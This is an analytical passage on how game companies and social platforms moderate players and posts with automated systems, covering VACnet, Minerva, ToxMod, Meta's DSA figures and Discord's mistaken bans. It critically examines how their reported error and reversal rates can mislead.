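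According to Kou and Gui's *When Code Governs Community*, Riot automated the system in May 2014 and kept human participation to a minimum. Kotaku Australia lists three reasons Lin later gave for dropping the Tribunal: jurors saw only bad behaviour and became biased towards punishing, verdicts came too late for offenders to learn from them, and the system worked only in English. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the 220,000 Korean cases in the researchers' data. The first suggests that the bias persisted after the payments ended.

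#### Learning from the juries

Blackburn and Kwak had already tried to predict verdicts from the Tribunal's records. Given a random punished case and a random pardoned one, their model scored the punished case higher 80% of the time. The most useful predictors were the emotional tone of the accused player's chat and the number of complaints from teammates. The model was best at recognising cases that juries had pardoned overwhelmingly, so using it could have spared many innocent players a long wait.

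They also concluded that the model could replace juries with no real loss of accuracy, since juries agreed with Riot's staff about 80% of the time. But the model's figure measures how well it ranked cases by the juries' verdicts, not how often it agreed with the staff. A model that copies juries imperfectly could easily agree with the staff less often than the juries did.

### Valve's juries and its cheat detector

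Cheating leaves clearer evidence than hostile behavior does. In Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, some players used programs that aimed for them. Volunteer jurors already watched replays of suspected cheaters through a system called Overwatch. Valve then added VACnet, a neural network that sends the jurors more cases.

PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* describes the method, based on a 2018 talk by the Valve programmer John McDonald. For each shot, the system records the weapon, the distance, the result, and how the player's view moved from half a second before firing to a quarter of a second after. The network takes 140 such shots from an eight-round window and estimates how likely a juror would be to convict.

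Jurors convicted in 15–30% of the cases that players had reported and in 80–95% of those that VACnet referred, so VACnet wasted far less of their time. However, a conviction rate measures precision only if the jurors are right, and Valve had trained VACnet to predict their verdicts. If jurors tend to mistake exceptionally good players for cheats, VACnet will learn to refer such players, and its conviction rate will still be high. Valve could test for this by giving jurors, without telling them, replays of professionals who had played on supervised computers.

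The figures also leave out the cheats that VACnet missed, and McDonald acknowledged that subtle ones were still difficult to detect. After retraining, the conviction rate could briefly approach 100% until cheaters adapted. In the official summary of the talk, McDonald (2018) also states that certain types of cheat had fallen by a factor of a hundred. This is a company claim, and McDonald does not specify the types.

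Keeping the jurors made sense at this scale. Players were then completing about 600,000 ten-person matches a day, so the detector could make six million errors daily. If it wrongly flagged one innocent player in 10,000, it would refer 600 of them to the jurors each day. If the jurors wrongly convicted 5% of those, 30 innocent players would be convicted. The true figure would probably be higher, because an innocent player who looks guilty to the detector is more likely than average to look guilty to a person.

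That protection depends on the jurors being people. Kotaku Australia reported that a British teenager known as 2Eggs built a separate AI called HestiaNet and connected it to an account that judged Overwatch cases. If many players did this, VACnet would increasingly learn from the verdicts of other machines.

### FACEIT's Minerva

FACEIT, which organises competitive Counter-Strike matches, developed its text chat moderator, Minerva, with Google Cloud and Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. According to GamesIndustry.biz, Minerva became fully automated in August 2019 after months of training to reduce false positives. Hartmann and colleagues later measured the errors of Perspective and four other moderation services on hateful text.

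Minerva can issue a decision within seconds of the end of a match. According to FACEIT's *verbal_abuse/spam FAQ*, a player first receives a warning, then a 24-hour ban from matches for continuing, with another 24 hours for each further incident. The ban appears on the player's public profile while it lasts. In its first month and a half, Minerva issued 90,000 warnings and 20,000 bans for verbal abuse and spam.

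Game Developer reports FACEIT's main result, a 20.13% fall in toxic messages from 2,280,769 in August to 1,821,723 in September. August has one more day than September, so the daily average fell by 17.5%. The total also depends on how much people played, and many players go back to school or university in September. A count per 1,000 messages would have adjusted for the amount of play, and a comparison with matches without Minerva would have been better still.

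Other measures fell less. The number of players who sent toxic messages fell by 8%, according to Robinson, which means much of the improvement came from people sending fewer such messages or being locked out for a day. TheGamer's *FACEIT Takes On Toxicity With Machine Learning* describes early results in which messages above a "very high" toxicity score fell by only 7%. As in the study of Facebook's deletions, the counts also leave out anyone who merely learned to disguise an insult.

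FACEIT says that false positives are infrequent and that the threshold for a ban is quite high, but it gives no error rate. GamesIndustry.biz reported that FACEIT later planned to let players review the cases Minerva flagged, which would have brought back something like a jury.

### Voice moderation in Call of Duty

Speech is harder to police than text because it disappears unless someone records it. In August 2023 Activision, the publisher of the Call of Duty shooting games, began using ToxMod, a system from the company Modulate that analyses players' words, volume and emotion. The rollout began in North America and expanded to most of the world that November with the release of Modern Warfare III. ToxMod picks out suspicious conversations, examines their context and passes likely violations to Activision, according to Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation*. Penalties are usually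 mild, and an offender who loses voice and text chat can still play the game they bought.

#### What the companies report

Activision published its first results in Call of Duty's January 2024 progress report. Modulate (2024), a summary of the companies' joint case study, then gave more results, as did GamesBeat's *How ToxMod's AI impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat*, which covers the same study. Activision gave later figures in Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) and *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025).

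| Source | Players' exposure to abusive voice chat | Repeat offending |
|---|---|---|
| Call of Duty, January 2024 | Severe cases down about 50% since Modern Warfare III's launch | Down 8%, month over month |
| Modulate, June 2024 | Down 25% in Modern Warfare II and Warzone | Down 8%, month over month |
| GamesBeat | Down 50% in Modern Warfare II and Warzone, 25% in Modern Warfare III | Down 8%, month over month |
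| Call of Duty, October 2024 | Down 43% since January 2024 | Down 67% since June 2024 |
| Call of Duty, November 2025 | Not given | Down 43% in Black Ops 6 and 38% in Warzone since December 2024, for all disruptive behaviour |

These accounts differ on which games saw the 50% fall and which saw the 25% fall. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Hearing the Problem* (2025), a teaching case, places the 50% fall between late August and October 2023, before Modern Warfare III came out. It repeats the companies' numbers, so it doesn't establish which account is right.

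The 2025 report also counts more than 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties since the launch of Black Ops 6, over twice as many actions as two years earlier. This increase, which Activision presents as progress, could also come from worse player behavior, coverage of more languages or more mistakes by the system. The report gives no figure for mistaken penalties.

The companies' strongest evidence is the early North American test, which compared players under voice moderation with a control group. Modulate's case study states that moderation increased the number of active players. If the companies assigned players to the groups at random, this is a good design, because the moderated group's count falls when punished players quit. The case study also attributes about half of the offences to first-time offenders, but this is less informative because a new system treats everyone as a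 first-time offender the first time it detects an offence.

#### Players who disappear from the figures

Activision reported in 2024 that 80% of the players it had penalised for voice chat did not offend again. A decade earlier, according to MCV's *Incidences of homophobia, sexism and racism in League of Legends have fallen*, Riot claimed that 91.6% of negative players in League of Legends never committed another offence after one penalty.

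In such figures, a player who leaves counts as reformed. Suppose 100 people receive a voice penalty and 20 offend again. If 40 of the others have quit or moved their conversations elsewhere, only 60 still talk in the game, and a third of those have reoffended. A reporter at Dot Esports suspected that some punished players had switched to Discord, a separate chat service. A mute also prevents voice offences while it lasts, whether or not the player has learned anything. It would be fairer to count offences per hour of unmuted play and report separately how many people left.

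In academic research, Blackburn and Kwak also treated players who never returned to the Tribunal as reformed. Kwak and colleagues later acknowledged that their anonymised data couldn't show how players behaved after a verdict.

#### What academic researchers have analysed

*Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) studies how to choose which players to monitor when monitoring everyone costs too much. The researchers work at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), but their work is not fully independent, because Activision supplied the data and, according to Caltech, has a sponsored research agreement with the university.

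They used 207 million records from the first month of Modern Warfare III, each covering one player in one match. ToxMod had flagged 0.037% of these, or about 77,000. Even if no two flags came from the same match, that is fewer than one match in 200. Modulate reports that at least 25% of players in its control group were exposed to severe harassment. The games and measures differ, but both figures could be accurate, since a small risk in each match adds up over dozens of matches.

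The reward for monitoring a player is 1 − *c* if ToxMod flags them and −*c* if it doesn't, where *c* is the cost of monitoring. Ignoring a player earns 0. If *p* is the probability of a flag, monitoring pays when *p* is greater than *c*. Since the system has to learn *p* as it goes, it also monitors players about whom it is unsure, using the rule

estimated *p* + *δ* × standard error > *c*,

where *δ* sets how much it values new information. With *c* = 0.001 and *δ* = 2, it would monitor someone with an estimated probability of only 0.0004 if the standard error were 0.0005, because the sum is 0.0014.

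The estimates came from eight facts available before a match, including skill, recent complaints and whether the player had joined with friends. By monitoring 30% of the records, this method found 72% of the flagged behaviour. A simpler method, which monitored people at random and then kept monitoring anyone it caught, found 48%. Circumstances therefore predicted abuse better than a player's history did. This fits Riot's claim, reported by GamesIndustry.biz, that 87% of toxicity in its game came from ordinary players having a bad day.

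The system earns the same reward for a false flag as for a correct one, so if ToxMod misheard a particular accent, the system could learn to monitor the situations in which people with that accent play. Unequal monitoring also distorts penalties that build up with each offence. Playing with friends multiplied the odds of a flag by nearly five, so a platform might monitor people who play with friends more often. If it monitored one player in 80% of matches and another in 20%, the first would collect four times as many strikes for the same behaviour.

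Neither Morrier and colleagues nor a second Caltech study tested whether voice moderation improves conduct. The second study, summarised by Modulate's Mark F. (2025) in *CalTech x Activision Research*, found that players exposed to abuse took longer to join another match and were more likely to become abusive themselves. These findings give companies a reason to reduce abuse, but the evidence that ToxMod has done so still comes from Activision and Modulate.

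#### How much a complaint is worth

Modulate found actionable evidence in only about 23% of players' complaints, close to the 15–30% that Valve's jurors upheld. Tribunal juries punished 84% of the accused, but their cases opened only after hundreds of complaints. A complaint is weak evidence on its own but much stronger when hundreds of people who don't know one another make the same one. However, waiting for hundreds of complaints leaves many victims unprotected, especially since only one player in five reports abusive voice chat, according to Activision figures in *Over 2 Million Call of Duty*.

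### False bans

Anti-cheat software that checks for tampering has made the clearest confirmed enforcement mistakes in games, clearer than those of systems that judge behaviour. In October 2023 the chipmaker AMD released a graphics driver with Anti-Lag+, a feature meant to make games respond faster. It altered how the game's code ran, as many cheats do, and Valve's software banned people who used it in Counter-Strike 2. Valve warned players to avoid the feature and promised to reverse the bans, and AMD withdrew the driver.

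A jury would have helped here, because replays would have shown players aiming normally. Valve had both kinds of evidence available in principle, and requiring both to indicate cheating before a permanent ban would protect players who are only running unusual software. However, some real cheaters, especially subtle ones, would go unbanned for longer.

In October 2024, Activision confirmed that it had fixed a flaw in Ricochet, its anti-cheat system, that had led to bans on legitimate accounts in Modern Warfare III and Warzone. Cheaters had used the flaw to get other players banned. Activision said that only a small number of accounts were affected and that it had restored them all. A hacker who claimed responsibility told the news site TechCrunch that thousands of players had lost their accounts. Both claims could be true, since a few thousand is a tiny share of Call of Duty players.

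Once Valve and Activision understood these faults, they could look for every account affected. When a chat classifier misjudges a player after one heated match, there is no group of similarly affected accounts to look for, so the player has to persuade someone to review that match.

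## What platforms' published figures reveal about error

Game companies have reported drops in abuse but have published hardly any figures on how often they penalize players by mistake. The largest social media platforms publish more about error, partly because the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to report how accurate their automated systems are. Most of their other figures don't measure error.

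### Five common figures

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | Posts the platform took down | Whether they broke the rules, and what stayed up |
| Proactive rate | Share of posts acted on that the platform found before any user reported them | Violations that nobody found |
| Prevalence | Estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking posts | Serious harm to small audiences |
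| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were right | Most of what matters when offences are rare |
| Reversal rate | Share of appealed decisions overturned | Decisions that nobody appealed |

Removal counts can jump without any change in enforcement. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025. For the second half it reported 112 million, but that total included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026).

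A high proactive rate can even come from mistakes. TikTok's worldwide rate was 99.1% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026). Suppose software finds 990 violations and users report another ten, for a rate of 99%. If the software also removes 1,000 harmless posts that nobody has reported, the rate rises to 99.5%.

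Prevalence comes closer to measuring harm because it includes posts that the platform missed. But it counts views, so a post that a million people see weighs a million times as much as a threat that only its target sees. This weighting makes sense for nudity in a news feed but not for a harassment campaign against one person.

Platforms also decide what counts as an appeal. From early 2020 to early 2022, Meta couldn't always offer a second review, so it let some users say they disagreed with a decision. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that the company left those objections out of its appeal figures.

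### What 1,000 reversals can mean

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 2,000 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 1,000. The reversal rate is 50%. The share of removals that were wrong depends on two numbers that the platform doesn't publish:

error rate = reversals / (removals × *a* × *s*),

where *a* is the share of wrongful removals that users appeal and *s* is the share of those appeals that succeed. This assumes that reviewers never restore a post that really broke the rules. The table also assumes that every justified appeal succeeds.

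| Share of wrongful removals appealed | Wrongful removals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 4% | 25,000 | 25% |
| 2% | 50,000 | 50% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only when people whose posts broke the rules appeal as often as people whose posts didn't, as in the last row. If reviewers also reject half the justified appeals, the 10% in the third row becomes 20%. A random sample of 1,000 removals would give a much better estimate of the error rate than the 2,000 appeals. If 100 of the sampled removals turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 8% and 12%.

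Real categories differ as much as the rows of that table do. These EU figures for the first half of 2025 come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), with the percentages calculated from its totals.

| Reason for removal | Removals that drew a complaint | Complaints that succeeded | Removals restored after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
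| Adult nudity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| All posts | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Meta restored the same share of Facebook removals under its cybersecurity rules as under its hateful conduct rules. Comparing the share of complaints that succeeded makes cybersecurity enforcement seem much less accurate, because few people complained about those removals and nearly all of those complaints succeeded. These rates are approximate, since some complaints concern posts that Meta removed before January.

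A reversal rate can also rest on very few appeals. *Report Appeals*, published by Tumblr's owner Automattic, covers people who contested how the blogging site handled their reports. Automattic approved none of the 161 appeals, but it had classed 159 of them as invalid and rejected only two.

### Automated decisions in the EU's records

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" for each post or account they restrict. In September 2026, the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

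That share reveals little about social media. In *DSA Transparency Database*, Maynard regrouped the records by platform and found that most statements come from Google Shopping, which files hundreds of millions a month, nearly all about product listings.

Some individual platforms automate a far larger share of their removals. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed around 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. On Facebook, software made 81% of the removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025.

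Nobody could learn this about Facebook from the Commission's database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared 630 million statements from eight platforms with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use the Commission's standard templates. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their statements as fully automated, although Meta's reports describe extensive automation. X marked practically all of its decisions as manual but reported making them on the day the posts appeared, a combination the researchers call implausible.

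Many actions were also missing. The next table counts the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules.

| Platform | In the platform's report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube (excluding adverts) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |

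For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat's discrepancy was in the opposite direction. Its report listed 2,961 such actions, while the database contained about 1.76 million. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or systems produce the two sets of figures. Late reporting is also a problem, since half of X's statements arrived more than a month after the decision.

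#### The error rates platforms state

The new templates require platforms to report precision and recall as well as accuracy for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. These are some of the overall figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
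| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (excluding adverts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% although its software misses nearly half of all violations. If all three of YouTube's numbers describe the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and the software found roughly one in 670 of those. A system that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy. YouTube may have defined recall differently from the other platforms, in which case the recall figures aren't comparable.

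Social Media Today (2026) also reports TikTok's 97.6% figure, describing it as the share of automated decisions that proved correct. TikTok made about 105 million automated removals in those six months, so the remaining 2.4% would be about 2.5 million mistakes.

Before the templates, Meta used an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of items that Meta restored after its software had acted on them. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta concedes that some restored posts weren't errors and that some errors are never reversed, and calls the rate only a rough guide.

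For posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The rate for every language is above the overall 4.1%, so the overall rate must include something else that Meta seldom restores, probably closed accounts. Meta closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU in that period, mostly under its "account integrity" rules, and restored fewer than 1% of them after a complaint.

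Italian's high rate doesn't prove that Meta's software is worse in Italian. Italian speakers may complain more, or Meta may be better at finding its own mistakes in that language. A platform could also lower its overturn rate by making appeals harder, and the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta doesn't let users challenge decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

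### When an outside body decides

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Users can also take a case to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

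One of them is Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin. It asks the platform for the disputed post and checks the decision against the platform's own rules. The results below, from its *Transparency Report* (2026), cover April 2025 to March 2026 and include only cases in which it saw the content.

| Dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
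| The platform left a reported post up | about 2,160 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

In another 7,378 cases the platform never supplied the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Including those cases raises the share overturned from 59% to 88%. The "more than three-quarters" in RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*, which covered the centre's first report, also combines default decisions with decisions made after reviewing the content. A default decision is evidence that the platform didn't cooperate, but not that it had judged the post wrongly.

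Even the 59% doesn't represent platform decisions in general, because cases are filtered before they are counted. Users have to know that the centre exists and think the case is worth the trouble. The centre doesn't take disputes about copyright, impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. The platform then has to hand over the content. For suspended accounts, platforms did this in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. If platforms find it easier to supply well-documented cases, the 35% for suspensions could be too low.

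Some complainants also search for failures. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the cases about posts left up, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without their cases, the rate for posts left up would fall from 63% to a little under 60%. Such searches can't measure how common failures are, but they are a good way to find weak spots. In cases from digiQ, a Slovak group, the centre overturned 84% of the decisions, mostly about hate speech in Slovak.

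In the first half of 2025, people who had reported Facebook posts complained 1.94 million times that Meta had left the posts up. Meta removed the post in about 10% of these cases after a second review, whereas the centre overturned 55% of the Facebook decisions of this kind that it reviewed. The centre's cases are probably stronger, but Meta and the centre may also interpret the same rules differently. The centre had made more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

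### Meta's change of enforcement in 2025

In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals the month before may have been mistakes. At the same time, it raised its thresholds, relaxed its rules on hate speech, and added layers of review before some removals. It also said that its software would concentrate on illegal and severe content, and that it would mostly wait for a user's report before acting on milder violations.

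Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half by the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter they were down by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

SMEX, a digital-rights group, objects that the fall in mistakes is partly a result of enforcing less. Removing fewer posts does reduce mistakes, even when the moderator is no more accurate. At 85% precision, a platform makes 1.5 million mistakes if it removes 10 million posts and 750,000 if it removes 5 million. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that the number of mistakes changes with the amount of enforcement.

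Precision isn't affected in this way, and Meta began publishing global figures for it later that year. It was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). At the end of the first half of 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Since the estimate for December 2024 implied 80 to 90%, the improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. The earlier estimate also excluded large spam attacks, so the figures may not cover the same things.

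An error rate near 10% still affects many people. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Meta emphasizes that these were less than 0.1% of everything posted. In the next quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period.

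#### How Meta measures precision

Meta takes random samples of the posts it acted on and has people label them again. Sometimes two people judge the same post and a third settles any disagreement, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). This works much better than counting appeals, since it includes people who never appealed. But the labellers apply Meta's own reading of its rules, and the samples cover most but not all enforcement.

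A worldwide average can also hide low precision in one category. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts on Facebook each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If precision were 92% on 300 million spam posts and only 50% on 10 million posts for violence and incitement, the combined precision would still be 90.6%. Meta measures precision by category when it calculates the number of mistakes, so it could publish those results too.

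#### Harmful content after the change

Prevalence stayed low and, in Meta's words, largely unchanged for most problem areas. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose much more.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
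| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

By these figures, the share of views roughly tripled in 18 months. It is impossible to tell how much of that increase came from the change in enforcement, because Meta changed how it labelled the samples partway through the series. Meta did accept that its effort to reduce mistakes contributed to the first rise. For hateful conduct, comparing figures from before and after January 2025 would be misleading even with perfect labelling, because posts that the relaxed rules allow no longer count as violations.

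Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. It had said that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence in its 2026 reports. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples used to estimate prevalence, any kind of nudity they fail to recognise would be missing from both the removals and the estimate.

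### The 77% figure

An often-repeated figure about wrongful removals comes from an internal Facebook document of December 2020, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* (2021) reported that, according to the document, algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson said the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

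The Associated Press reported on the leaked documents in the same month but attributed the 77% to human moderators (MPR News, *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, 2021). WIRED's account is the better source because it gives the document's date and subject and includes the company's denial, but we can't settle the conflict without the document itself.

The phrase "wrongly flagged 77% of the time" is also ambiguous. It must mean that 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, a precision of 23%, because software that flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have removed most of Facebook's Arabic content. If one post in 1,000 supported terrorism, software that caught 90% of those posts would have a precision of 23% even if it flagged only 0.3% of harmless posts.

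In July 2026 EFF repeated the figure without mentioning Facebook's denial, presenting it as how often algorithms deleted nonviolent Arabic content. The figure describes a system from before 2021, so it can't be used as a current error rate.

Other evidence does support the general complaint about Arabic. Facebook found internally that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed, according to an Associated Press story in Arab News (2021), though this reversal rate has the problems described above. Outside researchers later examined almost 450 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine and judged that more than half hadn't broken Facebook's rules (University of Edinburgh, *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict*, 2025). These posts concern a single conflict, so the result doesn't confirm the 77%.

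### Conflicting figures and a random audit

For Facebook alone, the sources give at least five answers to the question of how many removals are wrong.

| Figure | Place and period | Wrong or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts restored after a complaint | EU, first half of 2025 | 3.3% of removals |
| Automated actions on posts later undone | EU languages, first half of 2025 | 5.9–24.7% |
| Errors implied by the precision in Meta's DSA report | EU, second half of 2025 | 4% |
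| Errors implied by Meta's random samples | Worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | just under 10% |
| Removals overturned by Appeals Centre Europe | EU, April 2025 to March 2026 | 55% of 341 disputes |

The first and last rows are compatible, because one is a share of all removals and the other is a share of a few hundred disputes. The third and fourth are harder to reconcile. Meta's software may be more precise in the EU than elsewhere, or more precise than its reviewers. Another possibility is that the DSA figure also comes from restored posts, since 4% is very close to the earlier overturn rate of 4.1%.

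An ordinary audit wouldn't resolve this. Outside auditors checked that Meta had calculated its enforcement figures for late 2021 according to its own criteria. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes their warning that other acceptable techniques could give materially different results.

A random sample of decisions, judged again by people the platform doesn't employ, would settle the matter. These reviewers should see removed posts and posts left up mixed together, without knowing which is which, because a reviewer who knows that a post was removed may defer to that decision. They would also need the surrounding conversation and a good knowledge of the language, including its dialects. Platforms would have to keep deleted posts long enough for the reviewers to see them.

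By sampling 1,000 removals in each of the EU's 24 languages, auditors could measure an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points per language. Measuring missed violations takes more work, because at a prevalence of 0.2%, auditors would have to examine 100,000 randomly chosen views to find about 200 violations. Permanent bans need a separate sample because they are too rare to appear often in a general sample of penalties.

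Article 40 of the DSA already gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues cite work showing that researchers have met substantial barriers in using it. The statements in the Commission's database do not include the posts themselves, so no one can use the database to judge those posts again.

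## Incidents in which the penalty exceeded what was intended

A platform's error rate counts every mistake equally, whether the moderator hid one comment or permanently closed an account. Incident reports can show how a minor mistake leads to a severe penalty, but not how often this happens, because the cases that become public tend to have many victims, a well-known victim or a strange cause.

### Discord's bans over harmless images

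In early July 2026, people complained that the chat service Discord had banned them for posting pictures of chessboards, game textures and the Minecraft inventory screen. One user said that Discord had classed a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended their account, according to Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026).

Discord then explained the mistake in a series of posts on X. The forum user donn, in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, reproduced them. By Discord's account, this is what happened:

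1. A user uploaded a harmless image, and Discord's software compared it with known harmful material.
2. The software found the image similar enough to count as a match.
3. It should then have paused the user's uploads until a member of staff had looked at the image. Because of a bug, it banned the account.
4. Staff reviewed the case and cleared the account.
5. The restriction should then have ended automatically, but the same bug kept the ban in place.

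Discord knew that similarity matching produces false positives, so it had planned a mild first step and a human check. A bug made the first step severe and then prevented the check from having any effect.

Discord has not said why a chessboard would match anything harmful, but the way perceptual hashing works may explain it. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) draws on Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to describe the process. The software turns the image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. A simple version might write 1 if a square is brighter than the one to its right and 0 if it is darker. A row of a chessboard would then become 1010101. A row of pale inventory slots with dark gaps between them could produce the same string, whatever the slots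 contain. If the bank held one image with a similar regular pattern, many unrelated grids would have hashes close to that image's hash.

Discord may have used another method, though. Its *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes both hashing and a machine-learning model that compares what images depict, and such a model could confuse grids for different reasons.

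Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, attributed about 200 mistaken bans to grid-like images and about 8,000 to "other benign images", according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, though several headlines and summaries blamed grids for all of them. Discord counted about 8,200 accounts from May until the week before its statement, plus 200 over the following weekend.

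Depending on when in May the bug began, it banned roughly 130 to 240 accounts a day, for a total of 8,200. The weekend that exposed the problem had 200 bans, or 100 a day, so it was probably no worse than the weeks before it. But the people banned that weekend had something odd in common and could compare their experiences, while the thousands banned over other images had no such pattern to point to. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* traces the controversy to one user's post claiming that any picture of a square grid would lead to a ban.

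#### Whether Discord skipped human review

LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* and the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), both report that the glitch bypassed human review. Windows Central assumed that human review had taken place, and found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban.

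If Discord's account is right, both versions are misleading, because no person approved the bans before they took effect, but staff did review the cases afterwards and reached the correct verdict. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) describes upload restrictions that became bans and cleared accounts that stayed banned. More reviewers would have helped if Discord had skipped the review, but not here, because the software didn't apply their decisions.

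Nobody outside the company has confirmed Discord's account. Discord says staff always review flagged content before it takes any action, but pausing someone's uploads during the review is already an action. It does not say how long the reviews took, or why nobody noticed for weeks that cleared users were still locked out. It says it has unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central found a community note on X, a correction written by users, that disputed this.

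Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the 8,400 accounts are about one in 24,000 of them, but that fraction isn't an error rate for the matching software.

### A cartoon in the wrong match bank

Discord says its staff review anything that is not an exact match with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for recognising known abuse images. Exact matches are only as reliable as the bank of known images, even though they seem safer to act on. If the bank contains an image that doesn't belong there, the software will wrongly flag every copy.

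In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It parodied the national police crest by showing three officers beating a person lying on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank for material about criminal organisations. Meta can set a bank to check only new uploads or to scan old posts as well, so the mistake could affect an old comment. Only three people had viewed the comment, and nobody had reported it.

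Meta requires two reviewers to agree before adding an image to this type of bank. If each wrongly approved 2% of harmless images and their errors were independent, both would approve only 0.04%. But reviewers who see the same police crest and bloody figure, perhaps without knowing the local politics, are likely to make the same mistake. The Board does not explain how the cartoon passed this check.

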